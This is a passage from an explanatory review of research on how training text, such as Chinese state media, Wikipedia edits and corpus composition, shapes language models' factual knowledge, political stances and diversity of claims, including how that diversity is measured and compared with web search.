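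Removing only the sentences that linked a subject to the answer caused less than half of the drop. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model picked up many of the facts from the surrounding text. Similarly, a model might still learn a fact that an encyclopedia leaves out if enough other passages hint at it.

English text was a poor substitute for the missing Persian text. When the Persian text never mentioned the subjects, the model gave correct answers in Persian for only 40 percent of the facts it got right in English. For subjects from the Persian-speaking world, the figure was 25 percent, no better than before the model was trained on Persian. Half of those subjects appeared fewer than about 300 times in the English text, while the typical globally famous subject appeared about 196,000 times. So a gap in one language's text can persist in a model's answers in that language, even if English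 sources cover the subject.

The models had only 572 million parameters, and larger ones may transfer more knowledge between languages. The experiment also tested facts with one right answer, and the results might differ for opinions.

### Training on Chinese state media

The best evidence on opinions comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which contains six studies, including one training experiment. The researchers collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call all of this state-coordinated media.

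For the experiment, they used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had trained on very little Chinese. They gave copies of it further training on up to 64,000 documents of one of three kinds:

- news articles that followed a government script
- other news from state-controlled media, with similar topics, dates and lengths
- random Chinese web pages that did not match either collection of state-coordinated media.

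They then fine-tuned every copy on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. They gave each copy 144 prompts in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a copy without the extra Chinese training. If the extra training made no difference, answers from the copies that had it should have been judged more favourable about half the time.

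After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's new answer was more favourable almost 80 percent of the time. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the copy with no extra training and the copy trained on web pages answered that it is. The copy trained on unscripted news answered that it is not and described a hybrid system, while the copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

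The scripted articles had more effect than the unscripted news, although both sets were in Chinese and covered similar topics, so neither the language nor the topics can explain the whole effect of the scripted articles. It is unclear why they had more effect. They may have done so because they repeated the same phrases, or because they praised the government more.

The experiment also differs from ordinary pretraining in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. The Chinese documents were the only text in their stage of training, and they came near the end, when text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues therefore present the result as a plausible mechanism rather than an estimate of what happens in commercial models. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and with other training settings.

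The 80 percent figure also measures tilt rather than narrowing. It counts how often an answer became more favourable, not how much more favourable it became or how many views it included. A model could score 100 percent by adding one favourable remark about the government to every answer, without dropping any criticism.

### How much state media is in real training text?

Waight and colleagues looked for state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public corpus of web pages in 167 languages. They compared documents by their runs of five consecutive words and counted two documents as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two 500-word articles with no repeated runs would match if they shared about 100 of their 496 runs, for example because both contained the same 104-word passage.

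By this test, 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64 percent, matched a state-coordinated article. The share was much higher among documents on political subjects, reaching 24 percent for one set of keywords. Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would remove only a small part of the matched text.

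There are about 41 times as many state media matches as documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That comparison understates Wikipedia's importance because it includes copies of state media anywhere on the web but not copies of Wikipedia on other sites. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied text from both sources, they found 12 times as many matches for state media as for Chinese Wikipedia. Many developers also add Wikipedia to their web data separately, which would reduce the ratio further.

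Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised state media. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the models had trained on such text, but it doesn't show that the text changed the views they express.

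### Comparing answers in different languages

If Chinese state media influences commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and asked nine research assistants which was more favourable to China. On average, 75.3 percent of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

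The same pattern appeared in four models when another model did the judging, and when the questions came from real users. Larger models showed a bigger difference. Claude 3 Opus gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 88 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet.

These audits can't establish that state media caused the difference. Chinese writing that the government had no part in may also be more favourable to China than English writing is, and in the training experiment even ordinary Chinese web pages moved the answers in that direction. Developers may also treat Chinese and English differently in post-training.

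The last study tried to separate state control from language by comparing 37 countries. Each has an official language with at least 70 percent of its speakers living there, so the country's own media probably supply much of the text about it in that language. Where the press was less free, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or slightly less so. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison, and it was specific to questions about the country itself.

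Countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in other ways, such as how safely ordinary people can criticise the government online. Suppressing that criticism would also count as state control, but it isn't the same as a model learning from state media. Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that the influence of state-controlled media best explains all six together. That argument seems reasonable as a case that the effect exists, but it doesn't estimate the effect's size.

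The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, according to an article its researchers wrote for Good Authority, a political science site, so the models in it were old by the time it appeared. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated three of the studies on newer models for a companion website. *Cross-National Audit*, one of its pages, lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among them. (Those models have since been superseded too.)

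The main results held up. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and press freedom and favourable answers were still strongly negatively correlated across countries. The newer tests also used better judges. *Model Audit* describes a panel of six models from different developers, whereas in the original study GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude 3 Opus judged Anthropic's.

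The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases, but part of that increase may come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer models got different instructions and could give longer answers.

### What carries over to encyclopedias?

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large amount of one kind of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. They also tested official advice on vaccine schedules from dozens of countries, and the results suggest that institutions other than state media can have a similar influence.

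English Wikipedia meets these conditions only in part. It is large, but English is the most common language in most corpora, and Wikipedia supplies under 1 percent of the text in most recent ones. A point also usually appears in only one or a few encyclopedia articles, while hundreds of newspapers may print the same government script. Developers can partly compensate by training the model on the same article several times. Wikipedia meets the conditions better in a small language where it supplies much of the available text, or on an obscure subject that few other websites cover.

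A government that controls the media can suppress competing accounts as well as add its own, so a model has less opposing text to learn from. But Wikipedia can't remove a newspaper article or a blog post from the web, so a model may still learn the views that Wikipedia omits.

Baidu Baike is closer to state media because its contributors work under Chinese censorship. In 2021 Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, who also worked on the *Nature* paper, compared it with Chinese Wikipedia. They trained a set of word embeddings on each encyclopedia. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear around it. The two sets associated concepts such as democracy and freedom with very different adjectives. This is direct evidence that the choice of reference work can change what a program learns. But word embeddings are much simpler than language models, and each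 set was trained on a single encyclopedia, without the rest of the web to dilute its influence.

### Can volunteers influence models by editing Wikipedia?

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 edits that a group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians had made to 115 Wikipedia pages. The edits added sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. The researchers concluded that a small editing campaign like this measurably changes how language models handle animal welfare.

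Brazilek and colleagues first used TrackStar, a method that compares how a document and a question would each shift the model's internal numbers during training. A document scores high if the two shifts point the same way. They paired each of 36 edited sections with another section of the same article, such as one about a company's history. They used Llama 3.1 8B to score all 72 sections for 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 other questions about the same companies and people.

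The edited sections took 68 percent of the top five places on the animal welfare questions and 52 percent on the other questions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Pairing sections from the same article is a sensible way to allow for differences in popularity and writing quality, but text about animal welfare should score higher on questions about animal welfare whoever wrote it. The result shows that the method can identify a relevant passage, but it doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without the edits.

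The other two tests involved training a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B:

1. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned it on 118 of the edits and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They then used a method called MAGIC to estimate how much worse the model would predict the questions if each document had been missing. They repeated this five times with the documents in different orders. The ten most influential documents for the animal welfare questions were all edits every time, while for the other questions edits took four to six of the top ten places.
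2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the edits and another on the random passages, then measured how well each predicted both sets of text. On the edits, perplexity (where lower is better) was 8.4 for the copy trained on them and 12.4 for the other copy. It was 11.9 for the original model.

The second result is weaker than it looks because the improvement could be simple memorisation. The paper's abstract describes the animal welfare text in this test as "held-out", which would mean that the model had not trained on it. But according to the methods section, the researchers tested each copy on the same two sets of text they had used for training. A model that has just trained on a passage should predict that passage better.

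The random Wikipedia passages are also a poor control because they were about other subjects. Neither test can separate the effect of these edits from that of any text about animal welfare. A newspaper report on the same supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens might have had just as much influence. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they measured how well models predict text, not what a chatbot tells its users.

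They nevertheless argue that the edits have already influenced the largest commercial models. They estimate that a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would dilute the edits only about 1.7 times as much as their small model, assuming developers give Wikipedia three times its normal weight and train on the corpus three times. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the dilution at two to five times.

This calculation wrongly treats the small model as if it had been trained on the edits among a trillion tokens of pretraining text. In the fine-tuning tests, the edits were half or all of the documents. If the edits averaged 250 tokens and a large model trained on each of them nine times, they would make up about one in every 56 million training tokens. The assumed weight for Wikipedia is also too high for some recent models. Olmo 3's developers, for example, used only about two thirds of their Wikipedia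 text, and used it only once.

Brazilek and colleagues also point out that the same information appears in news reports, company statements and campaign material, which would reinforce it. A large model is therefore more likely to have learned the information, but less likely to have needed Wikipedia to do so.

The researchers have an interest in the result, though the paper discloses their connections to animal welfare organisations. One of them belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and the paper recommends editing Wikipedia as a cheap form of advocacy. Even if the effect is real, it may widen the range of views a model expresses, because the edits added sourced criticism to articles that had contained little about animal welfare.

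### Do models share the politics of their training text?

Ceron and colleagues made the broadest comparison of training text and model opinions, studying three families of models whose published corpora did not overlap. They counted left- and right-leaning documents and used a language model to record whether documents supported or opposed eight general policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration.

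For each policy, they calculated a corpus's stance from the number of documents in support, $S$, and in opposition, $O$:

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

A corpus with 70 documents in favour of a larger welfare state and 30 against would have a stance of 0.4. To measure the models' stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. They put each statement to a model in 72 forms, 30 times each, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. They compared each model's eight policy stances with those of its training text.

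| Training text | Model | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation of stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, main pretraining | Olmo 3 base | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolma 3, midtraining | Olmo 3 base | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 11B | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia 12B | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example answers for fine-tuning | Olmo 3 after fine-tuning | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Ranked answers | Olmo 3 after preference training | 4.46 | 0.93 |

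The average correlation was 0.88, including one more comparison, with the final version of Olmo 3. This is very high, but each correlation is based on only eight policies, and five of the seven comparisons involve Olmo 3. The result for Pythia was not statistically significant because the model gave many invalid answers. Ceron and colleagues say that the correlations don't show that changing the text would change the models.

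A larger problem is that the stances of the four pretraining corpora are so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model's stances have a correlation of 0.88 with those of its own corpus, and that corpus has a correlation of 0.96 with another, the model's correlation with the other corpus must be between 0.71 and 0.98. A model could therefore match a corpus it never trained on about as well as its own. The high correlations would be expected if models get their politics from their training text, but they would also appear if all the models had some other common influence.

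### A corpus without Wikipedia

The similarity between the four corpora is more useful as evidence about Wikipedia because one of them excluded it. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) built their corpus entirely from web pages and blocked everything from wikipedia.org. They wanted to show that ordinary web pages were enough to train a good model, and to let other developers add Wikipedia later without duplicating it. They also avoided quality filters that learn from examples of good text, which can favour pages resembling Wikipedia's, and relied mainly on simple rules and removing duplicates.

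RefinedWeb's political lean was still much like that of the other corpora. It had 2.27 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, a higher ratio than in Olmo 3's corpora but a lower one than in The Pile, and it leaned the same way as the other three on every policy. Wikipedia's own pages can't explain this lean in RefinedWeb, and they probably aren't the main reason for it in the others, where Wikipedia's share is at most about 1.5 percent.

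Wikipedia could still have had an indirect influence. Penedo and colleagues blocked Wikipedia's own domain, but copies and translations may have remained on other sites, along with pages by people who had used Wikipedia for research. They also blocked Reddit, arXiv and several other popular sources, so Wikipedia's absence isn't the only difference between RefinedWeb and the other corpora. Two corpora can also have the same average stance on migration even if one contains many more distinct arguments about it.

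The similarity also doesn't show how a model would behave without Wikipedia, because Falcon2 11B trained on more than RefinedWeb. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lists encyclopedias among the model's other sources and describes a final training stage on 500 billion tokens from a private collection. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) names Wikipedia as one of the curated sources for the previous generation. Falcon2 therefore probably trained on Wikipedia, even though RefinedWeb, the corpus Ceron and colleagues compared it with, excludes Wikipedia.

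### The missing experiment

RefinedWeb would be a good starting point for the missing experiment, which would compare the range of views in matched models trained with and without reference works. Its public version contains 600 billion tokens, and Penedo and colleagues have trained models with 1.3 and 7.5 billion parameters on RefinedWeb alone. Researchers could add different amounts of Wikipedia and train otherwise identical models on each version. Olmo 3's developers collected 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks text. One copy of that text would make up about 0.6 percent of the training data, and seven copies about 4 percent. If Wikipedia narrows the range of views, the effect should grow with its share.

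Even with this design, adding Wikipedia could increase the number of claims a model learns just by adding more text about the subjects Wikipedia covers, whether or not that text comes from an encyclopedia. Oji and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by removing random text as a control. Here the best control would be the same amount of extra text about the same subjects from books, newspapers or other websites, repeated the same number of times.

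A cheaper version would change the text on only a few hundred disputed subjects:

1. Divide the subjects at random into two groups.
2. Train one model without encyclopedia text on the first group, and another without encyclopedia text on the second. Remove copies and rewritten versions as well, and replace them with other text about the same subjects.
3. Ask both models about every subject hundreds of times, in many different wordings.
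4. Count the distinct claims and views in the answers and how evenly they are spread, and measure any lean separately.

For each subject, one model would then have trained on its encyclopedia articles and the other would not. Differences between the two models that had nothing to do with encyclopedias would mostly cancel out across the two groups. However, this version could miss a more general effect. If training on encyclopedia articles makes a model give one agreed summary of any subject, both models would still do so because of the articles that remained. Detecting that effect would require removing reference works from the whole corpus.

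If a model trained without encyclopedias gave more varied answers than one trained with them, that would be the first direct evidence that reference works narrow a model's range of views. If the answers were equally varied, the rest of the corpus would probably be supplying the same views. It is also quite plausible that the answers would be less varied, because an encyclopedia article often describes several schools of thought, while a typical web page argues for one.

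The models would have to be large enough to give coherent answers about politics. Pythia 12B's many invalid answers suggest that 12 billion parameters may not be enough for an older base model, though simpler prompts might help. Researchers would also need several training runs of each kind, since two models trained on the same text in different orders can give different answers. They should test the models both before and after post-training, because post-training might hide a difference that pretraining produced.

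## Are models' answers less varied than a web search?

Wright and colleagues built a way to count the distinct claims in thousands of answers, which the missing experiment would need. They used it to compare 27 language models with ordinary Google searches. They didn't change any model's training text, so their results can show whether models' answers are less varied than search results, but not whether training on reference works is the cause.

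### Splitting answers into claims

The study covered 155 topics. Thirty were general ones, such as marriage and nuclear weapons, and most of the others were people or events linked to one of 12 countries, such as Nelson Mandela and the Berlin Wall. Wright and colleagues asked each model about each topic with 200 different prompt templates. They did this twice, once with the model relying on what it had learned in training and once with retrieval, which gave it passages from web pages to read before it answered. This produced about 1.7 million answers, which they processed in four steps:

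1. A language model splits each answer into short claims, each stating a single fact about the topic. The answers yielded about 70 million claims, or roughly 40 each.
2. A program turns every claim into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the six other claims with the most similar vectors.
3. A smaller model judges whether the claim and each of those six entail each other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be too.
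4. Claims that entail each other go into one group, and each group counts as one distinct claim.

Stopping after the second step and grouping claims by the similarity of their vectors would take much less computation, but two sentences about the same thing have similar vectors even if they disagree. Wright and colleagues give an example of a claim and its negation with a similarity of 0.94, where 1 is the maximum. A cutoff loose enough to group ordinary paraphrases would often put contradictory claims in the same group, which is a serious fault in a measure of how many different things a model says.

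Requiring entailment in both directions solves this problem but is strict. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" entails "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", but the reverse is not true, so the two count as different claims. A source that repeats the same facts at different levels of detail will therefore look more varied than it is. Wright and colleagues checked the splitting and grouping, partly by hand, and found the quality generally high but not perfect.

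### Weighing common and rare claims

Counting the groups would give a claim that appears once as much weight as one that appears in every answer. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Taxonomic and Phylogenetic Diversity* (Gotelli, Chao and Colwell, 2024) describes two imaginary woods, each with 20 species of tree. In one, every species makes up 5 percent of the trees. In the other, a single species makes up 81 percent and the other 19 make up 1 percent each. Two random samples of 20 trees contained 15 and 13 species in the even wood, but only three and four in the uneven one.

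Hill-Shannon diversity takes this difference into account. If $p_i$ is the share of all claims that belong to group $i$, the diversity is

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

Suppose a model makes four distinct claims about a topic. If each makes up 25 percent of the total, the sum inside the brackets is 1.386, and $D = e^{1.386} = 4$. If one claim makes up 85 percent and the others 5 percent each, the sum is 0.588 and $D$ is about 1.8. The model still makes four claims, but its answers are slightly less varied than those of a model that makes two claims equally often. By the same formula, the even wood has a diversity of 20 and the uneven one about 2.8.

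The sum on its own is the entropy, which many studies report as a measure of diversity. *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) explains why the exponential is better. A community of 16 equally common species is twice as diverse as one of eight, but its entropy is 4 bits, compared with 3. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy, which is the equivalent of the exponential for bits, gives 16 and 8. Doubling this number therefore means doubling the variety, whereas a change in the average similarity of vectors can't be interpreted this way. That average was 0.2 lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, both OpenAI models, and it is hard to know whether that is a lot. Measured by claims, GPT-5's answers were more than five times as varied as GPT-4o's.

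Hill-Shannon diversity also treats all groups as equally different from each other. Leinster and Cobbold argue in *Measuring diversity* that a realistic measure should account for how different species are, and the same argument applies to claims. Ten dates on which workers extended the Berlin Wall count as much as ten rival explanations of why it fell. A source with many facts can therefore score high even if they all support the same view.

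### Making the samples comparable

Comparing equal numbers of answers favours repetitive models. A sample of a hundred claims might include almost every claim a repetitive model would make about a topic, but only a fraction of those a varied model would make, so more sampling would raise the varied model's score much more. Roswell (2021), in *How to address sampling issues in biodiversity measurement?*, points out that two ecologists who survey the same slope with the same techniques can find opposite patterns in the number of species only because one of them sampled more.

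Wright and colleagues follow the advice of Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021), in *A conceptual guide to measuring species diversity*, and compare samples with equal coverage. Coverage is the chance that the model's next claim would belong to a group already in the sample. Researchers can't observe it directly, but they can estimate it from the number of groups that appear exactly once ($f_1$) and exactly twice ($f_2$) among $n$ claims:

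$$V = 1 - \frac{f_1^2}{n\left(f_1 + \dfrac{2f_2}{n-1}\right)}$$

If many claims have appeared only once, many others probably haven't appeared yet. For example, two hypothetical models might each produce 100 claims, with ten groups appearing twice in each sample. The first model's coverage is about 80 percent if 20 groups appear once in its sample, and the second's is about 40 percent if 60 do. To compare them, researchers would discard claims from the first sample at random until its coverage also fell to 40 percent.

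In the real data, the models' coverage ranged from about 20 to 80 percent, and Wright and colleagues reduced every model's sample to the lowest coverage that any model reached on the topic. The web pages usually had coverage below 20 percent, lower than any model's. Only collecting more pages could have raised it, so the search scores are probably too low. Because of the correction, the scores are useful mainly for comparing sources and don't measure the total number of claims a model can make.

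### Models against search results

To compare models with search, Wright and colleagues searched Google for the name of each topic and collected 20 pages, then another 20. They left out social media, PDFs and very short pages. The table shows each source's average diversity, estimated with a regression that allows for differences between models.

| Source of the claims | Diversity (equally common claims) |
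|---|---|
| Models without retrieval | 940 |
| Models with retrieval | 1,596 |
| 20 web pages | 2,333 |
| 40 web pages | 3,110 |

The most varied model, GPT-5, scored 2,621. The 40 web pages scored 18.7 percent higher, even though the method understates the diversity of search. A smaller set of 20 pages was about as varied as the answers from GPT-5 and the best models with retrieval. Both estimated gaps between search and the average model are statistically significant, but their margins of error are wide, at nearly 1,200 either way.

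Diversity rose from version to version in most sizes of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT models, with sharp increases in Gemma 3 and GPT-5, both released in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models hardly changed, though the largest Qwen and Llama models became less varied. Developers have since replaced even the newest models in the study. If diversity kept rising, some current models may now be as varied as the 40 pages, but confirming that would take a new measurement.

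Some of the gap between models and search may come from the length of the texts rather than from what the models learned. Each of a model's 200 answers has to introduce the subject from scratch, so the basic facts about the Berlin Wall are often repeated. Web pages also repeat the basics, but some are long enough to include details that don't fit in a short answer. The pages averaged about 12,800 tokens, six times the maximum length of an answer, though the median was about 2,100. A fairer test might ask each model for a few very long articles, or cut the web pages to the length of an answer.

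Sampling could also account for part of the gap. Wright and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, which would have kept out some rare claims that the models had learned.

Even if neither answer length nor sampling mattered, the comparison couldn't show which stage of training narrowed the answers, because all 27 models had been through post-training.

### Model size and country

Wright and colleagues found that larger models make a narrower range of claims, even though they generally know more. On a scale measuring this range, where a typical medium-sized model scored 910, small models scored about 219 points higher than medium-sized ones and large models about 186 points lower. The researchers suggest that larger models memorise more of their training text and so return to the same few likely claims when asked about the same topic in different ways.

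Another possible explanation is that small models make more mistakes. A model that invents a different birthplace for someone in every answer would add a new claim each time. The method doesn't check whether claims are true, so it can't show how much of the small models' advantage comes from knowledge and how much from error.

The same doubt applies to one of the results for countries. Without retrieval, the range of models' claims about people and events was about equally wide for most countries, but wider for Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. It would be surprising if models had learned more about Ethiopian history than about American history. Some of the extra variety may come from invented claims, since models tend to make more mistakes about subjects that are rare in their training text.

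Retrieval raised diversity by about 70 percent on average, but some countries gained much more than others. The biggest improvements were for general topics and for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. Wright and colleagues had run their searches from the United States, and they suspected that the results contained less about some other countries. The data support this. The more varied the search results were for a country's topics, the more retrieval widened the models' answers about them, with a correlation of 0.73. (The models read passages from the set of 20 web pages, with the order partly shuffled so that different prompts would draw on different passages. A commercial system that always retrieves the same top few passages might gain less.)

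### English and local-language Wikipedia

In the part of the study most relevant to reference works, Wright and colleagues examined whether models' answers about a country's people and history reflect English Wikipedia or the Wikipedia in the country's own language. They used InfoGap, which Samir and colleagues developed to compare language editions, to match claims in the models' answers with claims in the English and local articles. They then calculated the diversity of the claims that matched the English article and, separately, of those that matched the local one. They excluded answers written with retrieval because the retrieved passages could have come from Wikipedia.

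The test covered nine countries whose main languages have some of the most active Wikipedias, including the United States. Saudi Arabia didn't qualify, because the Arabic articles on its topics had too little content. For five of the eight countries other than the United States, the models' answers represented English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language edition. The other three showed no clear difference. The answers represented American topics better than those of any other country.

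This fits with the earlier evidence that language editions contain different facts and that models don't always carry knowledge from one language to another. If French editors record something about a French politician that English editors leave out, someone who asks a model about the politician in English may well not learn it.

But the comparison has several features that could favour English:

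- All the prompts and answers were in English. The same models might mention more local facts if someone asked in Korean or Portuguese.
- Every topic had to have an English Wikipedia article that its editors rated as reasonably substantial. There was no similar rule for local articles.
- The method measures the range of matched claims, not the share of each article that the model reproduces. Imagine an English article with 200 claims and a local one with 100. A model that knew 30 percent of each would match 60 English claims and only 30 local ones.
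- Matching an English claim with another English claim is probably easier than matching it with one in Hindi, and each missed match would make the local edition look less well represented.

Even if the gap is real, the models could have learned the English claims from newspapers, books and other websites, so a model trained without Wikipedia could show the same preference.

A comparison with the search results would be more revealing. Researchers could take the 39 or 40 pages in each set that aren't Wikipedia articles and measure what share of their claims also appear in English Wikipedia. If the share were much higher for the models' claims, models would be relying on Wikipedia's selection of facts more than the web as a whole does. That wouldn't prove Wikipedia was the cause, because models' answers and encyclopedia articles might both concentrate on the basics. Equal shares, however, would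 be good evidence against a strong effect.

### Counting only correct answers

One way to keep false claims from counting as variety is to check each claim against a source. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) split the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0 percent of them. An unsupported claim may still be true, so this check tests whether summaries match their sources, not whether they are accurate. A similar check on the answers that Wright and colleagues collected would show whether small models' extra claims have any support.

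The other way is to ask questions that have a known list of correct answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, gave ten models prompts such as a request for a short story about a well-known chemist, and used Wikipedia's list of people in each profession as the valid answers. In ten answers to the same prompt, the models named between 1.9 and 4 different valid people on average. Across all the prompts, the ten models together named only 2 to 24 percent of the people on the lists, depending on the profession.

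They found the same pattern in mathematics. There are at least 200 known proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They sampled models ten times each, and every response gave Euclid's classical proof.

The low percentages for professions are partly a result of the study's design. If each answer names one person, 100 answers can cover at most a tenth of a list of 1,000 names. Many people on such a list are not well known, so a model that followed the request would leave them out. The models' repetition is more telling, because there are certainly more than four well-known chemists.

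This result also makes it less likely that models give narrow answers because Wikipedia leaves people out, since everyone the models failed to mention was on Wikipedia's lists. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar found that the models could name many more people when asked repeatedly for someone new, so much of the missing variety was already in the models. Wikipedia might still affect which name comes up first, because it has much more text about Albert Einstein than about most physicists, but so do newspapers, textbooks and popular science books.

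### AI search and ordinary search

Many people now read AI-written answers inside a search engine, where the model has just retrieved web pages. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues compared these systems with ordinary search and found a much smaller gap than Wright and colleagues did. They put 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and five AI search systems, used a language model to list the main concepts in the results for each query, and calculated the share of those concepts that each system mentioned. On average, ordinary search covered 78 percent of the concepts, and the AI systems covered between 71 and 78 percent.

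The two studies may disagree because one measures concepts and the other measures claims, and two texts can cover the same concepts while making very different claims about them. The search-engine study also counted only the titles and short excerpts on Google's first results page, whereas Wright and colleagues used whole web pages. People may learn roughly as much from an AI answer as from skimming the search results, but they would probably find a wider range of claims by reading the pages.

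Ordinary search had a clearer advantage on queries where the systems agreed least, many of which were vague or ambiguous. It covered 67 percent of the concepts on these queries, compared with 55 percent for Google's AI Overviews and 48 percent for a version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search. When Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, the first ten search results all supported the same answer for only 16 percent of them. An AI system has to combine such results into one answer, and about a quarter of these answers were mixed, while the rest took one side. Some of the disagreement among search results may be noise, though, because a short excerpt can easily misrepresent its page.

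Ordinary search also depends on reference works. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) ran 11,000 real queries and found a Wikipedia page on Google's first page of results for 81 percent of them. The share must be at least as high for the topics Wright and colleagues chose, because every one has a substantial English Wikipedia article. Their search baseline therefore shows what a reader finds when an encyclopedia article is one source among many, not what the web offers without encyclopedias.

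AI search can cite reference works more often than ordinary search does. GPT-4o mini with web search typically cited three sources per answer. Encyclopedias and similar works made up 27 percent of its citations, compared with about 10 percent of Google's ordinary results. Huang and colleagues also found that the AI summaries drew slightly more on Wikipedia than on the other pages they cited. The length of Wikipedia pages probably explains some of this, since a longer page has more passages that could match a sentence in the summary.

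Researchers could use the web pages that Wright and colleagues collected to test how much an encyclopedia adds to the range of claims in a search. They would replace the Wikipedia article in each set of 40 pages with another page and measure the diversity again. The result could well contradict the idea that encyclopedias narrow the range, because a long Wikipedia article often contains more distinct claims than any other page in the set.

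## Do models express the range of opinions that people hold?

A model can make many different factual claims and still take only one side. To find out whether its opinions are narrow, researchers have to compare them with the opinions people hold, and the two can match in more than one way.

### Three standards

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can represent many views:

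- Overton pluralism: the model presents every reasonable answer to a question. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
- Steerable pluralism: the model can faithfully take on the view of a particular group or school of thought when a user asks for it.
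- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

A model can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence, with four options from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that explained the case for all four options, but always picked "a fair amount" when forced to choose, would meet the Overton standard and fail the distributional one. A model that gave one-line answers in the same proportions as the poll would do the opposite, because each user would see only one view. A third model would meet only the steerable standard if it always answered "a great deal" except when a user asked how a rural Republican would answer, and then got that right.

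None of these standards is always desirable. A model that presents every reasonable view may give weak ones more credit than they deserve, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Steering a model toward a group's views can produce stereotypes. A model that matches a population will repeat that population's harmful opinions, and it isn't obvious which population a chatbot with users worldwide should match.

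An article that follows Wikipedia's due weight rule comes closest to meeting the Overton standard, because it sets out every significant view in one place. Models that learned to answer like encyclopedias might therefore do fairly well by that standard but badly by the distributional one.

### Measuring the distance from a poll

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew's polls of Americans. They showed a model each question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next token.

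They illustrate the method with the gun question and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which they had prompted to answer as a Democrat. Its log probabilities for the four options were −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Raising $e$ to those powers gives 0.549, 0.449 and two numbers close to zero. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 55 percent for "a great deal" and 45 percent for "a fair amount". The table compares this result with an invented group of Democrats and an invented second model.

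| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Hill-Shannon diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats (invented) | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 3.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Second model (invented) | 30% | 50% | 5% | 15% | 3.1 |

The Wasserstein distance, $W$, is the least movement of probability that would turn one row into another, where moving further along the scale costs more. To match the Democrats, text-davinci-003 would have to move 15 points one step, from "a fair amount" to "not too much", and 5 points three steps, from "a great deal" to "not at all":

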